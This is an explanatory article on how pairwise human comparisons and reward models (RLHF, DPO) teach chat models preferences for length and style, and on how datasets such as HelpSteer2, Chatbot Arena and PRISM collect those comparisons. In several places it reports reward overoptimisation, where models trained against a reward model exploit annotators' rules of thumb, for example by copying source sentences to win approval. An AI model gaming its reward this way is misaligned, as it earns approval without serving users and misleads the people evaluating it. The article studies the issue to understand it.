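# Learning human preferences for the length and style of chat answers from pairwise comparisons

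## How comparisons between two answers train a chat model

Chat models such as ChatGPT are language models trained to answer requests in conversation. Part of that training uses pairwise comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Sometimes the person can also call a tie or say how much better one answer is. These people, called annotators, may be hired for the work or may be users of a chat service. Developers use many such choices to estimate which answers people tend to choose, then adjust the model to write more answers of that kind. This method works for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule. It also trains the model toward the annotators' tastes in length, formatting and tone.

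Suppose someone asks why leaves turn yellow in autumn. One answer explains in 40 words that green chlorophyll breaks down as the days shorten, revealing yellow pigments that were in the leaf all summer. The other, at 250 words, gives the same explanation and adds the red pigments that some trees make, the effect of cold nights, and a bulleted summary. Both are correct, and an annotator chooses the longer one.

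The developer now has a record of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, but not of the reason for the choice. The annotator may have liked the part about red leaves, taken the length as a sign of care, preferred bullet points, or skimmed both answers and guessed. A click on the short answer would have been just as ambiguous. The developer can learn very little from one click, and the combined effect of training on tens of thousands of them matters more.

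### From a pretrained model to a chat model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. At this stage it continues text but answers questions unreliably. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how their team at OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT.

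The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by a team of about 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, since ranking four answers gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36. The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The last step used 31,000 further prompts and no human labels. The assistant wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the assistant to produce higher-scoring answers.

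Developers can repeat the comparison and optimisation steps, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's answers each time. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is one form of preference fine-tuning, which means training a chat model towards answers that people would choose or that a reward model would score highly.

### The Bradley–Terry model

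To get from choices to numbers, most of this work uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score, r, and the chance that a person picks answer A over answer B depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 62% when the scores differ by 0.5, 73% when they differ by 1, and 88% when they differ by 2. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points is used to estimate who will win.

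The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 3 has no meaning by itself, and developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. For the same reason, a forced choice between two terrible answers doesn't show that both are terrible. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply, also has buttons for "tie" and "both are bad".

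*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses the formula, but to rank models, giving each model a single score across all its answers. A reward model scores each answer separately, including answers no person has seen, so it can be used for training.

Fitting a reward model means choosing the network's parameters so that its predictions match the recorded choices. Usually the network is a copy of the language model from the imitation step with a new final layer that outputs one number. For every comparison the developer computes

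loss = −log σ(r of the chosen answer − r of the rejected answer)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so that the quantity inside the logarithm is just the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the annotator actually made. If the network already scores the chosen answer 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the two equally the loss is 0.69, and if it has them the wrong way round by 1 point, 1.31. Training changes the parameters to bring the average down, and the comparisons that the network predicts worst pull hardest. If 62 of 100 annotators prefer the 250-word answer about leaves, the loss on that pair is lowest when the long answer scores about 0.5 higher.

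Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each option and discarded pairs that the annotator could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when one option is far better. This assumption caps any predicted probability at 95%. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the choices of four-fifths of their contractors at a time. The models predicted about 72% of those contractors' choices and about 70% of the other contractors' choices, compared with 50% for guessing.

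### Optimising against the score

With a reward model in hand, the obvious move is to train the chat model to score as high as possible. Done without restraint this goes wrong. The reward model has seen only a narrow range of answers, and far outside that range its scores are unreliable. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, usually the one from the imitation step. Write p(answer) for the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and q(answer) for the probability under the starting model. The quantity to maximise is then

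r(answer) − β log( p(answer) / q(answer) )

with β setting the strength of the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used a β of 0.05 for their final models. At that setting, an answer that training has made 100 times more likely carries a penalty of about 0.23 points, so the reward model has to favour it by more than that to justify the change. Averaged over the model's own answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which serves as a measure of how far the model has moved.

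Best-of-N selection uses the reward model without further training the chat model. The developer samples N answers from the chat model, scores them with the reward model and keeps the top one. The drift is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.2 for the best of 8 and 5.2 for the best of 512. Stiennon and colleagues' final models, trained by reinforcement learning, had drifted by 14 and 18 on the same scale. At equal average reward, however, people judged summaries from the two methods to be of similar quality. The drawback of best-of-N is that the chat model must generate N answers for every reply.

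Both methods can be pushed too far. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Quality rose at first, then fell, and under the heaviest optimisation the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They also found that, in their setup, the KL penalty limited how far the model drifted but did not measurably improve the true quality it could reach at a given amount of drift.

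More comparisons improve performance, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), performance grows roughly with the square root of the permitted drift or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Past a certain point, allowing more drift gains nothing unless the developer collects many times more comparisons. The "annotator" in those experiments was a large reward model, which made the fit very close (the law explained 97 to 99% of the variation), so it is unclear how closely human data would follow the law.

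### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same penalised objective. That objective has an exact solution: the best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning the equation round gives the reward in terms of the model:

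r(answer) = β log( p(answer) / q(answer) ) + β log Z

Z is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, and since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences, it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the chat model's own probabilities:

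loss = −log σ( β log( p(chosen) / q(chosen) ) − β log( p(rejected) / q(rejected) ) )

This is the reward-model loss from before, with β times the log ratio in place of the score. Training on it raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones and gives more weight to pairs the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate without this weighting. In their tests, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

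The algebra also shows how far a mild preference can move a model. In the pair of answers about leaves, 62% of people choose the long one. To fit that 62% exactly with β = 0.1, the model must make the long answer about 148 times more likely, relative to the short one, than it was at the start (a score difference of 0.5 divided by 0.1 is 5, and exp(5) is about 148). Reinforcement learning with the same β has the same target because it has the same objective. Overoptimisation can still happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that for DPO and its relatives, quality as judged by GPT-4 rises and then falls as drift increases.

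### One score for correctness and style

No term in these formulas represents the reason for a choice. The data consist of a prompt, a winner and a loser, and whatever made the winner win goes into its score. Suppose a flawless short answer scores 1.0. A longer answer with a small mistake might get 0.6 for its content and 0.5 because annotators like its length and layout, for a total of 1.1. The reward model then predicts that 52% of people will choose the longer answer, and optimisation favours it despite the mistake. A real reward model produces only the total, without splitting it into these parts.

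Researchers can try to separate the parts afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, treat the score as the sum of an underlying reward and a term that depends only on length. To estimate the two, they have to assume that the longer answer is, on average, no more likely to be the better one. That may be reasonable for some data, but the comparisons alone cannot establish it. In the leaf example, it would be false for anyone who wanted to know about the red leaves.

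InstructGPT's hedging is an early example of a style that was probably learned this way. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the size and density of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin and several other factors. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. They thought the contractors may have tended to reward hedging as a result, and that the reward model learned this preference.

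Annotators can favor a style without any such instruction, and even without considering style a priority. In the study *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in people's ratings of answers than any other measured feature, although it was not mentioned in the survey of their priorities. In their own written comments, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. Participants rated answers rather than choosing between pairs, but a reward model fitted to either kind of data would learn the same preference.

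The score reflects more than an answer's length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest difference in length between chosen and rejected answers, with too much overlap for length alone to separate them.

### From video clips to ChatGPT

Before the method was applied to language, Christiano and colleagues used it to train software agents on tasks whose goal is easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They chose comparisons over numerical scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some tasks, and they were just as useful for learning. Each judgement took three to five seconds on average, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach the backflip.

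*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text. Style was among the first things anyone taught a language model in this way, and only 5,000 comparisons were needed to make a model continue a passage in a positive or vividly descriptive style. Training models to summarize worked less well. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators rated the results highly, but the researchers warned that the models might be exploiting simple rules of thumb that the annotators relied on.

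Stiennon and colleagues returned to summaries, supervising their annotators more closely and collecting nearly 65,000 comparisons on Reddit posts. Because length could distort the results, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. Their models still learned to write longer summaries than the human ones. They fitted a regression that predicts people's choices from which model wrote each summary and the ratio of the two lengths, and used it to estimate preferences between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the share of people who preferred their best model's summaries to the human ones fell by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's advantage over one of the same size trained by imitation alone. Not all of that third is bias, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and coverage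 was part of what made a summary good.

Another of their tests showed that the reward model favored longer summaries more strongly than people did. Annotators made small edits to improve summaries, and the researchers checked how often the reward model scored the edited version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, nearly as often as a separate group of people preferred the edited version (84.1%). When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

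OpenAI applied the same method to general requests in 2022 with InstructGPT. Annotators preferred answers from its smallest version, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT followed in November of that year. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) said it had used the same methods, with human trainers ranking alternative replies in conversations they had held with the model. It listed as a known limitation that the model was "often excessively verbose". OpenAI attributed this to biases in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and to overoptimisation, for which it cited Stiennon and colleagues and Gao, Schulman and Hilton. It published no figures with this explanation and did not say how much each cause contributed.

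## Length, detail and concision told apart

When OpenAI called ChatGPT "excessively verbose", it could have meant that the model repeated itself or that it gave people information they hadn't asked for. An annotator may dislike one but like the other, so it helps to define the terms first.

Length is the number of words, tokens or characters in an answer. Detail is the amount of distinct, relevant information in it, whatever the word count. A concise answer gives what the request needs in few words, so a short answer that omits something necessary is not concise. A verbose answer uses more words than its content and the request require. Formatting is the layout of an answer, such as headings, bullet points, bold type and tables.

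Take the prompt "How do I soft-boil an egg?" and four possible answers.

| Answer | Words | Distinct relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Short and complete.** Lower the egg into boiling water, cook it for six minutes, then cool it briefly under cold running water. | 19 | 3 |
| **Short and incomplete.** Put the egg in boiling water, leave it there until it is done, then take it out and serve. | 19 | 1 |
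| **Long and informative.** Lower the egg into boiling water, cook it for six minutes, then cool it briefly under cold running water. That time suits a large egg straight from the fridge. Take off thirty seconds for a medium egg, and add a minute if you want a thicker yolk. Eggs also need longer at high altitude, where water boils at a lower temperature. | 61 | 8 |
| **Long and repetitive.** Great question! Soft-boiling an egg is easy. Lower the egg into boiling water, cook it for six minutes, then cool it briefly under cold running water. The key is timing, so make sure you cook it for six minutes. Once the six minutes are up, cool it under the tap. In short: boiling water, six minutes, cold water. Enjoy your egg! | 61 | 3 |

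The three facts a cook needs are the boiling water, the six minutes and the cold water. The incomplete answer leaves out the time, which matters because a cook can't see through the shell whether the egg is done. The informative answer adds the kind of egg that six minutes suits, the two adjustments, the effect of altitude and the reason for it, for a total of eight facts. Someone else might count "large" and "straight from the fridge" separately and get nine. Breaking that answer into bullet points would change its formatting but not either count.

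Counting facts by hand in thousands of answers is impractical, so researchers use proxies. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* measures informational density as the number of numerals and capitalised words (except those that open a sentence) per 100 words. If the egg answers used digits and each repeat counted, the repetitive answer would score as the densest, because it gives the cooking time four times. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (Elsweiler, Elsweiler and Ziegner, 2026) counts "nuggets" of information instead. In its simulated cooking conversations, a chattier style of user got replies that were up to 90% longer and contained up to 38% more nuggets. If both figures describe the same replies, those replies had about 27% fewer nuggets per word.

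Long answers can also be incomplete. In *When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 hardware engineers compared chatbot answers with the accepted human answers to 363 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The engineers found padding in 69% of the chatbot answers and 6% of the human ones. But 49% of the chatbot answers did not fully cover the human answer, though that may not be the only good answer. The engineers still found the chatbot's answer more readable in 58% of cases. They could see which answer came from a model, so their expectations may have influenced all of these judgements.

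### Hard cases

Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, a DeepSeek model replied "Jupiter", then described its diameter, mass and Great Red Spot. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an example of unnecessary length. The additions are true, but they are relevant to Jupiter rather than to the question, so by the definition above they add no detail. Sometimes, though, one word is not enough. The largest desert is Antarctica, but a reader who expected the Sahara may take the bare answer for a mistake. Adding that deserts are defined by low precipitation makes the answer believable.

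Someone who has never boiled an egg may need to be told that the water should cover it and that lowering it in with a spoon will stop it cracking, but an experienced cook would skip both details. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, point to research on the expertise-reversal effect, in which instruction that helps novices becomes redundant or even harmful for people who know more. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites a study of a chatbot that gave advice about laptops, where novices felt they learned more when each technical term came with a one-sentence explanation. Whether an answer is verbose therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, so it can't be judged by word count alone.

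Suppose the egg answer ended with "Runny yolks can carry salmonella, so cook the egg through if you are pregnant." That sentence is 14 words long, the same as the one about altitude. If it applies to one reader in twenty, the other nineteen read it for nothing. It is probably still worth including, because the twentieth could get salmonella while pregnant, whereas someone who misses the altitude advice gets an underdone egg. Measuring length or counting facts misses that difference. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* measures caution and caveat phrases separately from length, but counting phrases gives a salmonella warning no more weight than an empty "results may vary". Annotators who judge only for themselves will mostly see the caveat as padding.

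"17 × 24 is 408" is enough for someone who trusts the model. "17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, which makes 408" is longer but lets the reader check the answer, so the steps are detail for anyone who has to rely on the number. More working doesn't always make checking easier, however. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were best at spotting a model's faulty reasoning when its explanation was of medium length, rather than shorter or longer.

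### Desirability and information mass

If longer answers tend to contain more information, a judge who picks them may be responding to the information. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to pull the two apart for automated judges, language models that choose the better of two answers in place of a person. They assume that the quality a judge perceives in an answer z to a prompt x is made of two parts:

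Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

D is desirability, the probability that the judge accepts the answer. It covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and by definition does not depend on length. H is information mass, which is measured by conditional entropy and generally grows with length.

Entropy is a measure of unpredictability. In its standard form, conditional entropy is

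H(Z|X) = −Σ p(x, z) log p(z|x)

or the average surprise left in the answer once the prompt is known. Hu, Song and colleagues use a matrix version that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann: −Σ λ log λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of a matrix representing the text. Repeating a paragraph adds words and almost no entropy. But entropy takes no account of truth or relevance, and a string of random words would have plenty. Information mass is therefore a looser notion than detail, and the formula leaves it to desirability to penalise the irrelevant part.

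The tests used AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions. GPT-4 Preview (November 2023) wrote the standard answers and judged the comparisons. The researchers first kept entropy roughly constant and changed desirability. Answers pasted three times in a row won less than half of their comparisons with the single copy. Answers written to be biased, illogical, toxic or padded with broad, unrelated detail did much worse than the standard ones, while answers written to be logical or relevant did better.

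They then asked for brief or comprehensive answers without mentioning any other quality. The brief answers won 16% of comparisons against the standard answers, and the comprehensive ones won 66%. In a check with 25 technology professionals, the figures were 11% and 62%. The "concise" prompt asked for only the most crucial points, so its answers probably lost content as well as words. The experiment therefore shows that the judge favored fuller answers, but not how it would have rated a short answer with nothing missing.

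GPT-4 also wrote answers to fit set word limits, which competed against standard answers averaging 364 words:

| Words requested | Average words | Average entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 0.506 | 20.7% |
| 200–400 | 355 | 0.576 | 47.3% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 0.605 | 62.6% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 0.622 | 71.2% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 0.635 | 67.0% |

Entropy rises with each row of the table, but the win rate falls in the last one. Hu, Song and colleagues attribute this fall to a loss of desirability, such as lower consistency in very long answers. They may be right, but their framework doesn't measure desirability separately, so they could explain any drop this way. The triple-paste result is firmer because the researchers knew exactly what had changed. It shows that the judge doesn't simply pick the longest answer, at least when the padding is this obvious. These findings concern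 one family of automated judges in 2024, and the small human check is not enough to support a theory of how people choose.

### Excess length in YapBench

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues released in January 2026, measures unnecessary length against a written baseline. Each of its 304 prompts comes with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. There are 60 unclear or nearly empty inputs (such as ":):):)"), for which the baseline is a short request for clarification or an acknowledgement, 126 factual questions with very short answers, and 118 requests for a single line of code. The score for an answer is

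YapScore = max(0, L − B)

where L is its length in characters, ignoring formatting marks, and B is the length of the baseline. The benchmark takes a model's median score in each category and averages the three medians with equal weight.

For the request "Count lines in file.txt", the baseline is the 14-character command `wc -l file.txt`. An answer that also explains the flag and describes the output exceeds the baseline by 159 characters. A programmer doesn't need the explanation, but a beginner might want it.

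Across 76 models, average excess ranged from 23 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, to 1,427 for GLM-4.5. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, but release date explained little of the variation (a correlation of 0.21 over 57 models). Excess could also vary widely between categories for the same model. GPT-5 had a median excess of 8.5 characters on factual questions, the lowest of any model, and 272.5 on unclear inputs.

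With the complete 19-word egg answer as the baseline, the informative and the repetitive answer would each have an excess of about 220 characters. The incomplete answer would score zero, the best possible score, and so would an answer naming Saturn as the largest planet, because YapBench does not check correctness. Borisov and colleagues accept this because they chose prompts that almost any chat model can answer and that leave little room for useful detail. Their figures therefore measure excess length on simple requests, and can't be used to judge whether a 600-word explanation of a mortgage is too long. The researchers plan to add prompts where detail helps, so that the benchmark does not reward answers for being too short.

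*ConCISE* (2025) uses no baselines. It has a language model shorten an answer by summarising, extracting and pruning, and treats how much the answer can be shortened as a sign of redundancy. Borisov and colleagues object that this judges the original answer only against itself. For example, "Boil it" would look perfectly concise as a reply to the egg question because there is nothing to cut.

### Graded verbosity scales

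A rating scale can cover a wider range of requests than YapBench because it needs no baseline. In *SAGE*, Shea, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a language model to rate the verbosity of sales and shopping chatbots' replies from 0 to 4. A 0 means the reply is as short as it can be, even if it is wrong. A 2 means its length is average for the request. A 4 means it is particularly long or full of extra details for the request, whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail". Some developers collect similar ratings from human annotators.

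This makes the rating easier, because the judge need not decide whether the extra material is useful. It also loses the difference between the two long egg answers, which could both get a 4. Shea and colleagues rate helpfulness and relevance separately, and those scores could recover some of that difference. A high verbosity score shows only that an answer is long for its prompt, and treating it as a fault would penalise useful detail. *SAGE* treats scores below 2 on every scale as signs of a problem, so for verbosity it flags the short replies.

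### What a comparison has to hold fixed

An answer's word count is its number of facts times the average number of words per fact. If two answers differ in one of these three quantities, they also differ in at least one other, so a comparison between them can hold at most one fixed.

A test of length needs two answers with the same facts, correctness and formatting. The short complete egg answer and the repetitive one come close, at about 6 and 20 words per fact, but repetition also makes the writing worse, so a longer wording without repeats would be a fairer test. A test of detail should use answers with matching word counts, as the two long answers have. A test of concision needs two answers that both give the same reader everything the request needs, or the shorter one may lose because something is missing. A test of formatting should change the layout and keep the sentences the same.

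Researchers who work with existing answers can only approximate this. *reWordBench* (2025) checks one of its results on pairs that differ by at most 3 tokens, which leaves 100 to 250 pairs depending on the setting. Matching on length rules out length as the reason one answer wins, but the content can still differ. *CoLD* (2025), which studies reward models that score steps of mathematical reasoning, describes the opposite design, holding correctness at a reference value while length varies. Observed data cannot supply that comparison directly, so the method relies on causal assumptions.

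A result found at one answer length may also not hold at another. Wang and colleagues studied more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about health and finance. They treated repeated requests as one sign that an answer had been hard to use. In short answers, a more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated requests, but this association weakened as answers grew longer.

Shortening answers without holding their content fixed can remove detail along with the padding. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments with two methods that weakened the link between a reward model's scores and answer length. Both made the model worse at predicting people's choices overall, and its failure rate more than doubled on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

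## How the comparisons are collected

The collection procedure determines who compares the answers, what instructions they follow, which answer lengths they see, and whether they can call a tie. An annotator who picks the longer of two answers may have asked the question and needed the extra material, or may be judging answers to a stranger's question under written rules against padding.

### One comparison from prompt to label

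Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA built the public dataset HelpSteer2 with about 1,000 hired annotators in the United States. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure in enough detail to follow a single comparison from start to finish.

Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a website where people share their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers kept the users' prompts and discarded ChatGPT's replies. They dropped prompts that contained code or weren't in English, since their annotators had no expertise in code or other languages, then sorted the rest into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them. Each prompt was answered by two different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models, though people wrote about 6% of the answers. The two answers rarely differed only in length, so the annotator's choice also reflected content and wording.

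For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), at least three annotators read each pair of answers as Response 1 and Response 2 and score each answer separately. They then choose the better one and write a justification. The researchers released these choices as a separate dataset. The options run from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to 3 (Response 2 is much better) with no zero, and annotators can also mark both answers as invalid. The researchers keep the three choices closest together, average them and round to a whole number.

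If two annotators slightly prefer the short egg answer (−1 each) and one slightly prefers the long one (1), the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. The researchers leave such pairs out of reward-model training because the result is too uncertain. They left out 22% of the pairs for this reason. They had already removed 10% of tasks because even the three closest choices were more than two points apart.

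This filtering makes the training data cleaner, but it probably also removes evidence about length. Under the guidelines, annotators use "slightly better" only for minor differences and matters of personal preference. When they agree about the content but disagree about how long the answer should be, their marks tend to cancel out, and the filter removes the pair.

The side an answer appears on can also affect whether annotators choose it. In this dataset, Response 2 won 41.6% of the comparisons and Response 1 won 36.5%. The researchers suggest that stronger models may have supplied Response 2 more often, or that annotators favoured the answer they read last. If longer answers also appeared more often on one side, annotators who favoured that side could seem to prefer longer answers. Assigning sides at random prevents this on average.

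### Length in the written guidelines

The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* judged answers by four criteria in order of priority: following the instructions, correctness, formatting and clarity. Length comes under clarity, where they had to penalise "unnecessary verbosity" and irrelevant information. Completeness comes under correctness, two places higher, so a longer answer should win if it covers something necessary that the shorter one omits. If two answers tied in all other respects, annotators had to "prefer the shorter answer".

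The worked examples that accompany these rules still favor answers with extra facts. In one, an explanation of photosynthesis of about 250 words is preferred to one of about 120, partly because it gives "additional facts about photosynthesis". In another, a 50-word answer about renewable energy is preferred to a 43-word answer because it gives more information. Both results are compatible with the rules because the extra facts are relevant. But the annotator still has to decide, without guidance from the rules, when a reader has had enough relevant facts.

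*HelpSteer2* includes a separate score for verbosity, from 0 to 4. The scale has the same end points as the one Shea and colleagues gave to a language model, so a long answer counts as verbose whether it is padded or rich in detail. Under the guidelines, a very long list is usually verbose even if each item is short. In one example, the prompt asks for a yes or no on whether a paragraph contains religious comments. The answer "No" scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same meaning scores 3 and 2. Annotators who learned from these examples would favour short answers to closed questions and extra facts in answers to open ones.

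Ouyang and colleagues published the instructions that contractors used in the final evaluation of InstructGPT. These list "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful. For borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. The instructions for the training comparisons differed at least in their priorities, putting helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and the team revised them during the project. The warning against rambling may therefore not have shaped the comparisons that the reward model learned from.

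Guidelines can also encourage more text. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extended the NVIDIA data to programming, science and 13 languages other than English. They told annotators judging code to consider whether it had enough comments to be readable. They also had annotators skip any prompt that called for an answer of more than 2,000 words.

Instructions like these limit what researchers can infer from a choice. If annotators pick the shorter of two equally good answers, they may like brevity or may be following the tie-break rule. If they prefer longer answers despite a rule against verbosity, that is better evidence that they like length or something that comes with it.

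### Voting on one's own prompts

Hired annotators usually judge answers to questions that other people asked. The InstructGPT contractors wrote some of their own prompts at first, because the team needed instructions to train the earliest version, but most of the later prompts came from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to infer what the customer wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear. They acknowledged that a contractor's guess might differ from what the customer meant. This is a serious limitation for judging length, because a contractor can't know how much the customer already knows, such as whether someone asking about boiling eggs has ever boiled one.

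On Chatbot Arena, users write their own prompts and vote between two models' answers. The website reveals the models' names only after the vote. A user who can't decide may continue the conversation with both models until one seems better. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons over scores because it would be difficult to hold so many users to one grading standard. No rule requires voters to penalise verbosity, so they follow their own tastes in length.

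Users don't give reasons for their votes, and they can vote on questions they don't need answered. Some may be testing the models with questions they already know the answers to, so a concise reply that saves time is of little use to them. By January 2024, the site had collected about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user on average. Researchers can use this data to study how length relates to choices across the whole group, but they can learn almost nothing about one person's taste from three votes.

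Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collects comparisons during ordinary conversations (*SEAL Showdown Technical Report*, 2025). Users chat with any model they like, and the application occasionally invites them to compare two answers, one from the model they are already using and one from another model. The application hides both models' names. Users can decline the comparison only before the answers appear, so they can't skip a pair because the answers look too long to read.

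This setting is closer to real use, but users chose the in-flow model themselves, perhaps because they like how much it writes, and the conversation so far may have accustomed them to that length. Scale's statistical model includes a term for the average advantage or disadvantage of being in-flow, but this term doesn't show whether a user who rejected a longer answer from the other model dislikes long answers in general or has become used to short ones in this conversation.

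The two answers also appear as the models write them, so longer answers tend to take longer to finish. Scale records the differences in loading time, length and formatting, and it can estimate their effects separately as long as the three don't always change together. After the vote, the chosen answer becomes part of the conversation, and the application encourages the user to switch to the model that wrote it. Choosing the longer answer can therefore influence the length of later ones.

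Scale allows one Showdown account per verified user, so researchers with its data could follow the same person across conversations. But about 60% of Showdown participants made three or fewer comparisons, so most of these records are as short as those from Chatbot Arena.

### Several answers on a hidden scale

The PRISM dataset has much more data from each person. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was collected from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant who wrote it rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider had values from 1 to 100, which the researchers hid so that participants wouldn't anchor on particular numbers. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two alternative answers at each turn.

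PRISM contains more than 68,000 ratings, about 46 per participant, along with a survey of what each person wants from an AI system. Researchers can turn the ratings into pairwise comparisons, although participants never had to choose directly between two answers.

In PRISM, the researchers told the models to keep their answers under 50 words, to reduce the influence of length on the ratings and to spare participants a lot of reading. Both of the 19-word egg answers would fit within that limit, but both of the 61-word ones would exceed it. The models may not always have kept to the limit, and length can still vary between 10 and 49 words, but the data provide very little evidence about whether someone prefers 100 words or 400. Chatbot Arena has a wide range of lengths but very few judgements per person, whereas PRISM has many.

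Two years later, 530 of the participants returned for a follow-up experiment. They entered one prompt, saw answers from four models in random positions and chose the answer they liked best. They then talked to each model separately. Kirk and colleagues recorded the choice before these conversations because all four models had answered the same prompt at that point. Once the conversations diverge, a participant may rate one higher because of its topic, its number of turns or the length of its answers.

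### Ties, strength and separate ratings

The designs differ in what an annotator can express about a pair.

| Design | What the annotator records | What happens to ties |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | A quality score from 1 to 7 for each answer, then a ranking | Encouraged for answers of similar quality |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Slightly better, better or much better, or neither valid | No tie option, but averaging can produce zero |
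| Chatbot Arena | One answer better, tie, or both bad | Two buttons for pairs without a winner |
| SEAL Showdown | Left, right, both good, or both bad | Counted as half a win for each side |
| PRISM | A position on a slider for each answer | Only if two hidden scores are equal |

*HelpSteer2-Preference* leaves out a tie option to make annotators choose and look more closely at small differences. A forced choice can reveal a weak preference for a shorter answer that a tie option would have hidden, but it can also create an apparent preference where there is none. If many annotators who like both answers equally pick the longer one because it looks more thorough, the dataset will show a much stronger preference for length than they actually have. This dataset's written tie-break rule instead favors the shorter answer.

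A tie option avoids that problem but loses weak preferences. Showdown users can say that both answers were good or that both were bad, but Scale AI counts either vote as a tie. Its analysis therefore treats two answers that are both far too long the same as two that are both the right length.

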